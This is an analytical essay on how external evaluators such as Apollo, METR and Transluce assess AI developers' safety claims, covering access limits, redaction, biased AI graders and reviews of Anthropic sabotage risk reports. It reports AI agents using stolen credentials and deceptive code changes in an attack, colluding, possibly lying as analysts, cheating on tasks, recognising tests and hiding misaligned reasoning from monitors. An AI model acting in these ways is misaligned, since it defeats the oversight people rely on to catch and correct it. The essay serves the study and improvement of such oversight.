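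Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment of itself or its successors, or the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will assess four claims: that training didn't encourage subversion, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo knows the subject well because it has worked with OpenAI on stress-testing training methods meant to prevent such behaviour, but it formed some of its views alongside the people whose work it is now judging.

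Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR examines only one run of reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results, but it sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments. OpenAI chose the run by size. This is less worrying than an unexplained choice, because a developer that commits to showing its largest run can't substitute the one with the fewest problems. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

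Transluce starts from tests that OpenAI designed, so it risks accepting their basic approach, though its job of finding what they leave out should help counteract this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will use its methods for examining a model's internals to help with debugging and alignment, and that the main audience for this work is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will also publish some findings, but it is mostly supplying expertise, not checking OpenAI's claims. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public much information about whether they are safe enough.

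The four assessors checking OpenAI cover subjects that overlap only a little, so most of the claims will get at most one outside check. If Apollo misses a sign that training encouraged subversion, Goodfire might happen to notice it, but nobody is assigned to repeat Apollo's work.

Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the research team doing the assessment. Mother Jones is critical of OpenAI and has a conflict of interest, since its parent company has sued OpenAI. It is reasonable for OpenAI to reject people who pose a security risk, but it could also use this power to exclude a researcher with a record of finding faults. The approval process would be easier to trust if the assessors could publish how many people OpenAI had rejected and why.

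### Talking to employees

Employees can tell an evaluator things that are unlikely to appear in a safety document, such as which test everybody distrusts or which alert people have learned to ignore. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that employees "help you find your blind spots". She said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read OpenAI employees' messages on Slack.

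OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. If an employee OpenAI hasn't chosen approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Transluce can speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved in advance.

A short list of approved interviewees can greatly reduce an assessor's chance of hearing about a problem. Suppose ten employees know about a fault and each would independently mention it to an assessor with probability 20%. An assessor who spoke to all ten would have an 89% chance of hearing about it. If only three of them were on the approved list, the chance would be 49%. If nervousness also made each of those three half as likely to mention it, the chance would fall to 27%. The real effect could be smaller if OpenAI lists the people who know most, or larger if it lists those least inclined to complain.

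OpenAI's employees had reason to be nervous because the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in October. Korbak had been its technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, including Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research.

Hindustan Times gives the fullest account of what happened. In September, a news site published a story about the design of OpenAI's model Astra, and the company began looking for the source of the leak. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They asked to see the researchers' personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, a private messaging app. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three.

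Korbak says OpenAI told him he had broken its trust by dealing with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". He and Balesni both say that OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible to people, and that the version he shared contained no company secrets. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for a different reason, accusing her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she reported it when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press.

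OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that it didn't dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI has not publicly explained what else they did, and the three say they never received a written explanation.

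Nobody outside the company can tell from this who is right. A developer must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and it may have legal reasons not to publish the details. But the effect on evaluators doesn't depend entirely on whether OpenAI was justified. Employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong will probably avoid anything similar, including harmless conversations with an assessor. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but one would expect such fear.

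In a letter to OpenAI's board, the three asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and for OpenAI to keep its promise of embedded auditors. A research leader at the company told staff that it "strongly agreed" with their recommendations. The November agreements provide rules, and an employee on the approved list can now talk to Apollo with less fear of misjudging what OpenAI allows. But an employee who isn't on the list and knows something embarrassing has to raise it in a conversation that OpenAI will know about. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, which helps when they already know whom to ask for. An anonymous channel to the assessors would help more, with a promise from OpenAI not to try to identify the people who used it.

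### Redaction and publication

Control over publication creates another selection problem, because readers may see only part of what the evaluator saw. The rules have varied, even within 2026. METR let each developer approve which of its non-public information would appear in the public version of the Frontier Risk Report. When METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and that the evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions.

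Apollo negotiated better terms. It will publish two reports, one on what training encourages and one on the other three claims. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. It cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them. All four assessors can publish findings after OpenAI has removed confidential information.

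But the evidence for unfavourable findings will often contain trade secrets. Evidence that training encouraged subversion would probably include details of the training, so OpenAI could honestly call it confidential. It could then apply the rule more strictly to evidence behind criticism than to evidence behind praise, without breaking it. Apollo could guard against this by reporting how many redactions OpenAI requested for favourable and unfavourable findings.

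Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. There are fair reasons for this rule, since one engineer's offhand remark may be wrong, and employees may speak more freely if they know nobody will quote them. But it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate and important statement out of the report if there is no other evidence for it.

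Apollo's protection against this is what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo can list the questions it couldn't assess. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this weakens its own conclusions.

This right can give readers information even though they don't learn what OpenAI withheld. Suppose one in five of the statements Apollo wants confirmed would be damaging, and OpenAI declines to confirm half of the damaging ones but only a tenth of the rest. A reader who learns of a refusal should raise the probability that the statement was damaging from 20% to 56%. The evaluators in the summer pilot could not have pointed out a redaction this way. OpenAI also has a reason to refuse less often if it knows a refusal will look bad.

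### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Apollo used its right to speak within three weeks of the announcement. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

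According to *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), from the Arabic-language site Elbadil, an OpenAI technical employee known as roon replied that the part in question was the full training of the company's next frontier model. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, responded on 3 December by affirming the company's commitment to safety, but her response did not establish what Apollo can see.

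If roon is right, Apollo could reach a useful conclusion about whether training encouraged subversion in that model. A company's next major model is also a sensible one to examine, so OpenAI could choose it without having anything to hide. But one model's training records can't show whether OpenAI's models have attempted subversion during internal use, which Apollo also set out to assess. If Meinke is right, even the conclusion about training would be incomplete, because the model might have picked up the behaviour in a part of training that Apollo couldn't examine.

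They may also disagree more about what the agreement is good enough for than about what it permits. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says that the original terms already limited Apollo to agreed claims and specific models and periods. EconoTimes adds that Apollo had previously said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

Apollo accepted the terms anyway. This was defensible because limited access to OpenAI's training is better than none and may lead to more. But once an evaluator has signed, the developer can tell the public that it has embedded assessors, even if they cannot answer the questions people care about. Apollo reduced this problem by warning readers in its complaint, before it published any findings.

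Transluce has also said that its access wasn't comparable to an employee's. In a statement to NPR, carried by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. That explanation is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but a weaker answer to the criticism that Altman promised more. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is voluntarily letting credible evaluators in, but says it has not kept Altman's promise.

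### The developer's reasons for limits

Security is the most obvious reason to limit access. Evaluators who can train a model further, or study the filters that block dangerous requests, will learn how to get past those filters, and a leak of their findings could help criminals. A dishonest evaluator could also use an unrestricted model to carry out an attack. Even someone who sees only the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can work out secret details of its size and design. Developers also worry that evaluators will pass what they learn to rivals, perhaps without meaning to.

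Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and secure rooms for reading documents. The summer pilot at OpenAI is some evidence for this. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked with an escort on a company device that never left the building, and both described their access to OpenAI's internal infrastructure as deep. Such precautions can restrict where and how evaluators work without limiting what they examine.

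Another standard precaution is to give people only the information their role requires. This works well for an accountant who needs a known set of invoices, but badly for an evaluator looking for unexpected problems, because nobody can say in advance what the evaluator will need. A developer could instead let the evaluator search broadly under supervision and restrict what they take away.

Charnock and colleagues' list of security risks also includes damage to a developer's reputation if concerning behaviour becomes public. This harm is real, but it's a poor reason to limit an evaluation, because evaluations are meant to find such behaviour.

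Staff time is a better reason for limiting access. Somebody has to set up accounts, explain systems and answer questions, and the people best able to do this are often safety researchers whose own work would suffer. Charnock and colleagues recommend common standards to reduce negotiation over each evaluation, and a liaison to coordinate the work. A liaison saves time but also gives the developer influence over what the outside evaluator hears. Korbak had this kind of role at OpenAI, and says he raised concerns internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. A less sympathetic liaison could have made METR's work much harder without breaking any rule.

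Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, since developers often agree to outside assessments that no law requires. This argument is weak because developers' willingness to accept limited assessments is little evidence that they would gain from more thorough ones. Much of the benefit would go to the public, while most of the drawbacks would fall on the developer, so a developer acting in its own interest would probably allow too little access even if it judged the risks correctly.

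The hardest case is the models' architecture, or basic design, which Anthropic withholds even from METR, citing a high risk of leaks. But some of the dismissed OpenAI researchers' main safety concerns were about architecture. They feared that new designs would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps, making them harder to monitor. Apollo's fourth claim, that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, could therefore hold for only some designs.

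An evaluator who can't see the design can still test its effects. For instance, they could give successive models problems that take many steps to solve, and measure how often the written reasoning shows a step that the model must have taken. A sudden fall would be a warning, whatever the cause. But this test would detect the change only after the developer had built the model. Outside evaluators could object beforehand only if they knew about the plan, so at least a few would need access to the architecture, probably in exchange for agreeing not to work with a competitor for some time.

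## AI models as graders and reviewers

Evaluators with broad access to a developer's records can have far more material than they can read. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. A monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 of their transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Internal teams and external evaluators therefore both use AI graders for much of their scoring and reading.

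A simple AI grader receives a rubric and the material to be judged, and returns a score with a short explanation. More elaborate graders can also run code, open files and query databases to check whether another agent did what it claimed. People then compare a sample of the scores with their own.

An AI grader doesn't get tired or own shares in the developer, but a stray sentence in its prompt can push all of its scores in the same direction, and grading more material won't correct that. Even the order in which the rubric lists the possible scores can affect its scores, according to *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025).

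### Earlier verdicts in the prompt

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 language models for 30 human biases, including anchoring, and found each bias in at least some of the models. More recent experiments have tested models used as graders.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fairly good texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was a pass. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and included a previous score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average in this condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while the scores from one of the Llama models hardly changed.

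This may not be anchoring in the strict sense. A lower anchor should have a stronger effect, but in a closer look at one text, a previous score of 3.9 affected GPT-4.1 about as much as a score of 1.0. Perhaps the model inferred only that the text had failed before. The previous score was never a pass, so the experiment didn't test whether a passing score would make graders more lenient.

The same researchers also used 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories. An older model, Llama-3-8B, had put 222 of them in the wrong category. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes without Llama's label in its prompt, but only 11.3% when the prompt included that wrong label.

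Graders that can check the facts for themselves can still be swayed by other people's opinions of the work. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four such graders a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Depending on the grader and the type of task, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts the grader had got right without it. In one case, the grader confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, as instructed, but failed the agent anyway. An offhand remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work still overturned about 10% of correct verdicts.

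When the note changed a Claude grader's verdict, the grader had usually investigated properly and stated the right conclusion before deferring to the expert (67% of cases for Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Opus 4.7). These percentages should be treated with some caution because they come from a panel of AI graders that included Opus 4.7. The Claude graders also changed their verdicts more often when they had investigated for longer. That could mean extra work doesn't help, or just that difficult cases take longer and are easier to get wrong.

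An earlier verdict that falsely reported failure usually misled the graders more than one that falsely reported success, though the reverse was true for one of the five sets of tasks. The graders were judging whether an agent had finished a task, so the result may not apply to safety reviews. If it did, earlier verdicts would cause more false alarms than missed dangers.

### Who wrote the material and what the verdict is for

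A grader that prefers its own developer's models isn't necessarily biased, because those models may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by comparing how different graders judged the same answers. It used four families of openly available models, and no model judged its own answers. All four graders supported answers from their own family more than the other graders did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiarity may partly explain this, since text from a related model was about twice as predictable to graders, token by token, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%.

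Not every grader has this preference. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a small preference in Gemma and Llama graders but the opposite in a Qwen grader. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Evaluators therefore can't apply a standard correction and have to measure each grader's bias.

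In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the order of the answers affected the grader's choice much more than model family did. Swapping the two answers changed the grader's choice 55.4% of the time. These results may not apply to safety graders, which more often judge one output against a rubric.

Graders may also change their judgments when told what the scores will lead to. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three models label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. Some prompts included a statement that low scores would get the model under test retrained or shut down, or that high scores would get it released to millions of users. The graders mostly became more lenient. In the largest shift, a version of DeepSeek-R1 labeled 23.3% of borderline harmful responses unsafe when told about a release, down from 33.1%. A keyword search of its written reasoning found no mention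 of the consequences, so a person checking that reasoning would probably have missed the problem.

The overall evidence for leniency is weaker than it looks. Gupta and colleagues count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, but some of the 58 showed no change, and many comparisons involve the same responses. Still, a grader doesn't need to be told what its verdict is for, so evaluators lose nothing by leaving that out of the prompt.

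### When the people are separate but the grader isn't

Suppose a model sabotages its work in 10% of test runs, and an AI grader misses 30% of the sabotage because it accepts the model's excuses as plausible. If an internal team and an external evaluator both used this grader, both would report a rate of about 7%, even if they designed their own tests, ran them separately and never saw each other's results. Their agreement would wrongly appear to confirm that figure. The formula for the chance that two evaluators miss the same fault also applies here, with a correlation close to 1 for the grader's mistakes.

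In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, such as Slack messages, and organised them into 542 groups at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how the company carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude grader rated the AI's role on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (fully autonomous). Anthropic concluded that Claude "leads" 26% of the work (level AL4), up from less than 1% in February.

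Claude was the model being rated, the investigator and the grader. Using separate copies of Claude to investigate and grade may catch careless errors, but both copies could be too willing to believe an agent's account of what it had done. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

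The 26% figure depends heavily on how the grader separates AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, from AL4, where it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic puts just over 90% of the work at AL3 or above. If the grader wrongly promoted one in ten AL3 tasks to AL4, the true figure would be about 19%. Grader bias is a less likely explanation for the rise since February, because a constant bias should have inflated the earlier figure too, provided that Anthropic rated both months the same way. Anthropic could test for grader bias by having people, preferably from outside the company, rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

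### Analysing the Hugging Face attack

The outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face also relied on the developer's model. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and gave much of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran the same model. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" and said the AI analysts were about as capable as the agents they were studying.

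The investigators tried to check the analysts' work, but short extracts were hard to understand without a lot of context, and the analysts produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators often had to defer to the analysts. METR describes three resulting weaknesses.

Some errors probably remain. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice such mistakes.

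METR was also worried because the GPT-5.6 Sol analysts often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because the other attacking agents had approved it. The second review was worse than the first, but someone who only counted opinions would have been more reassured after it.

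Finally, the analysts might have lied. The investigators didn't catch them lying, but weren't confident they would have. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in the attack, and METR thought reading about this could make collusion more salient to the analysts.

METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors, but that nobody could have done the investigation by hand in the time available. Using AI was therefore reasonable, though some of the results deserve more trust than others. The investigators could test their method for reconstructing when agents acted because OpenAI gave them the exact times of 20 actions. They had no similar data for checking judgments about an agent's motives, and an analyst's sympathy for the agent would do the most harm in those judgments.

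A model from another developer might have been less lenient, but OpenAI would probably object to sending its models' raw reasoning to a competitor. An openly available model running on OpenAI's computers could have read at least a sample of the transcripts. It might have been a less capable analyst, but it would probably have shared fewer of GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes.

### Remedies for biased graders

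An AI grader is easier to blind than a person because evaluators can start a fresh copy that has never seen the earlier verdict. This works only if they control the prompt and the files the grader can open. Otherwise, they can tell the grader to ignore earlier verdicts. Brown and colleagues tested this instruction and three other safeguards on Sonnet 4.6. They gave the grader a note that always contradicted the verdict it had reached without the note, so the note was correct only when the grader had been wrong.

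| Safeguard | Correct verdicts overturned by a false note | Wrong verdicts corrected by a true note |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning about earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance based on the grader's past work | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist that requires evidence | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass that audits "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The warning isn't always an improvement. In 100 cases where the note contradicts the grader and is right half the time, the note would correct 15 wrong verdicts and make 9 correct ones wrong without the warning. With the warning, it would correct 6 and make 2 or 3 wrong, so the grader would be slightly less accurate overall. But an evaluator who wants a second opinion should still prefer the warning, or no note at all, because readers can combine two separate verdicts themselves. Warnings are also unreliable. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiments,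 a warning prevented the average loss of accuracy on the marketing messages but did not reduce the shift in scores on the one text they tried it on.

Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer seems to do little to stop AI graders from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the names addressed only about 8% of this bias. *UDA* (2025) even describes large models as favouring themselves less when the names are visible. If graders prefer familiar text, hiding the name would not remove that preference.

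Using graders from several developers should help with own-family preference, since each grader would favour a different model. Awuni and colleagues found that the choice of graders changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. But models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. Without seeing any earlier labels, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 76% of the marketing messages that Meta's Llama-3-8B had labelled correctly and only 22% of those it had labelled wrongly, a correlation of about 0.55. This may be partly because some messages were hard or their human labels were questionable. A panel also gives little protection if every grader reads the same false note, since all four graders tested by Brown and colleagues were susceptible to such a note.

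Human checks work best on a random sample that includes material the grader dismissed. About 99,950 of the transcripts that Anthropic's system flags each week never reach a person. If the system wrongly dismissed 1% of these, it would make about 1,000 mistakes a week. A random sample of 300 dismissed transcripts would have about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake, though the people reading them would still have to recognise it. Human judgement is also a noisy standard. The two researchers whose labels Awuni and colleagues used agreed on only 66.5% of 400 pairs of answers.

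Evaluators can also plant errors and count how many the grader catches. These experiments did so with false notes and wrong labels, and exposed weaknesses that an ordinary accuracy score would have missed. As with the planted faults in auditing games, the results apply only to the kind of error planted. An investigation like METR's could usefully add a few transcripts in which an agent does something plainly malicious and describes it in innocent terms, then count how many of the AI analysts call it malicious.

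## Internal and external findings compared

On several occasions since 2025, internal teams and external evaluators have both examined the same safety question and published their conclusions. The fullest record comes from Anthropic's risk reports, which METR has reviewed repeatedly.

### Three verdicts on Claude Opus 4

In October 2025 Anthropic published a practice version of the risk reports it expected to need for more capable models. The report covered sabotage by Claude Opus 4, meaning harmful actions the model might take on its own that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) called this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.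 It then examined nine specific ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of a later model.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had two reviews, one by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, an internal group separate from the team that wrote the report, and one by METR. According to the report, both reviews endorsed its assessment of the risk but doubted some of its arguments and evidence. The table draws on the report, on *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, in which a member of the report's team describes the process, and on METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

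| | Internal team | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Tie to Anthropic | Employees | Nonprofit with no financial relationship |
| What it read | The unredacted report and the information behind it | The unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, and Anthropic's answers to its questions |
| Its own work | Checked the facts and re-analysed many results | Questioned Anthropic, interviewed one employee, and drew on its own earlier tests of Opus 4 |
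| Overall risk | Agreed with Anthropic | Agreed with Anthropic |
| Main disagreement | Some of the framing | Whether Opus 4 could have bad motives without revealing them in its reasoning |

The three verdicts were far from fully independent. Both reviewers started from Anthropic's written case, and METR received a draft of the internal review soon after starting its own. Some METR employees had also commented informally on earlier drafts of the report. METR did have its own measurements of the time horizons of Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1. Anthropic also allowed METR to ask Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4.

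The two reviews would have been more informative if the teams had finished their lists of faults before exchanging them. Reviewers can estimate how many faults both teams missed in the same way that ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking some fish and checking what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose the internal team finds 12 faults and METR separately finds 10, with 6 in common. METR has found half of the internal team's faults, so it has probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at around 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain undiscovered.

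Now suppose METR reads the internal review first and adds two of its faults to its own list. Each list then has 12 faults, 8 of them shared. The calculation gives a total of 18, which leaves only 2 to find even though the report hasn't improved. Even with separate lists, the total would be too low if both teams tended to miss the same faults, but readers could at least calculate an estimate from them.

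### A mistake that METR's questions exposed

Anthropic's case depended partly on Opus 4's written reasoning. If training had penalised the model for writing down harmful thoughts, their absence from that reasoning would be weaker evidence that the model had none.

Early in its review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm or deny a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model's reasoning to look acceptable and that training hadn't punished the model for reasoning about deception. Anthropic replied that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

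*Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* quotes Anthropic as admitting that "internal miscommunications" on this subject became clear only in response to METR's questions. Anthropic also said that working with METR had sped up changes to its practices. It had moved away from this kind of training pressure in the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

This is the clearest case of an outsider improving a developer's risk report. METR found the problem by getting Anthropic to put an assumption in writing and then asking what it was based on, which required no secret data or unusual technical skill. The internal team had the same information, but an employee can easily suppose that a colleague has already checked something so basic.

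The discovery also depended on Anthropic's honesty. METR didn't inspect the training itself, and a developer with something to hide could have repeated its first answer. METR tried to guard against this by interviewing employees who hadn't seen the company's official answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had completed only one interview, a small check on a long list of answers, and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies in it. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

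METR concluded that Opus 4 might have learned, almost by instinct, to leave misaligned goals out of its written reasoning. The model might also recognise a test without reasoning about it, which would make its good behaviour during tests weaker evidence of safety. These concerns slightly reduced METR's confidence, but it still agreed that the risk was low because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had shown little sign of such behaviour.

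The two sides sometimes interpreted the same data differently. Anthropic had trained Opus 4 not to exploit flaws in how its work was scored, but only when it caught the model doing so, which could have taught the model to hide its cheating. Anthropic argued that if the model had been learning to hide it, mentions of cheating in its reasoning would have fallen faster than cheating in its code. Both fell at the same rate. METR replied that nobody knows what rates to expect from a model that is learning to hide its cheating. Settling this disagreement would require training a model known to hide its cheating and measuring how fast each fell, rather than collecting more data of the same kind.

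Internal evaluators were not always more confident than external ones. Anthropic said it lacked high confidence in its efforts to draw out Opus 4's sabotage skills. It also said that leaks of its own secrets were the route to harm it was least able to rule out, whereas METR raised no objection to Anthropic's treatment of leaks.

### Reviewing a report while its authors revise it

Anthropic revised the 2025 report in response to the reviews, and METR then revised its review. METR had originally raised 23 objections, classing 17 as minor and 6 as significant, meaning that those 6 added real uncertainty to a claim without overturning the conclusion. Its published review had 12 objections, some of them new, so at least 11 of the original ones no longer appeared. METR gave these totals in a footnote but published only the final review.

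METR dropped some objections because Anthropic changed the report, and others because Anthropic privately explained itself. The report probably improved, but its agreement with METR's review became harder to interpret because each had changed in response to the other.

METR handled this better with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent the report on 11 February 2026, received METR's draft review two weeks later, and returned a revised report on 3 March. METR published separate reviews of the February and March versions, both titled *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

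| Review | Significant issues, before and after revision | Minor issues, before and after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (2025) | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 |
| Opus 4.6 (2026) | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 |

METR (2026) expected Anthropic's public report to resemble the March text, so readers needed a review of that version. But METR recommends the February review, which covers the report as METR originally received it. This is good advice for anyone who wants to know how far to trust Anthropic's own process, because the February text shows what the company could produce by itself. The March text reflects METR's help, which Anthropic may not have next time.

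The removed objections also show why a shorter list of objections isn't always evidence of a safer model. Two of them were that Anthropic had made a claim about a route to harm without explaining its reasons. An author can resolve such an objection by giving the reasons or by deleting the claim. Either change improves the report, but readers learn nothing new about the model from a deletion.

The overall verdict stayed the same in both reviews. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". As in 2025, it had read a draft of the internal team's review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, a power METR wants to remove from future agreements. In the end, METR only reworded one minor point to protect confidential information about how Anthropic had trained the model.

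### What METR found in the Opus 4.6 report

One of METR's two major objections to the report was that Anthropic's alignment tests might not be sensitive enough, because Opus 4.6 could often recognise that a scenario was artificial. METR had reason to suspect that the tests had missed something. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different software and methods of detecting cheating for the two models. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of attempts.

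Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR marked its view of this claim as "uncertain", and it was the only claim in the report that METR didn't at least mostly agree with. The two could still agree about the overall risk because Anthropic had other arguments, including that the model's abilities were limited and that the company had safeguards on how it used the model.

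METR's other major objection was that the evidence for those limits was weak. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of its staff, in which none of the 16 participants believed that Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But three of them had originally said this was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after a follow-up, which METR thought might have pressured them.

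If Anthropic followed up only with those five, it rechecked only "yes" answers, so the follow-up could lower their number but not raise it. The sample was also very small. Even if one in six employees had believed the model could replace a researcher, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them about 5% of the time.

Anthropic also gave METR evidence that Anthropic's own report had made the model look too dangerous. In a test of how well models could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, Opus 4.6 had done considerably better than earlier models. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had flaws and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth but slightly more worried about undiscovered flaws in Anthropic's other experiments. METR's response was sensible, since a team that wanted only reassurance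 would have considered only the lower score.

By the time METR finished, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic demonstration of new abilities. Anthropic couldn't have known this when it wrote the February report, and METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion without this evidence. A few weeks without incident are weak evidence about rare catastrophes, but somewhat better evidence about the model's abilities, because many users were trying to find out what it could do. Part of the agreement between METR and Anthropic was therefore based on events after the release rather than on Anthropic's argument.

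### The same conclusion for different reasons

The gap between the argument and the conclusion was wider in METR's next review. In another February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section of the report in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

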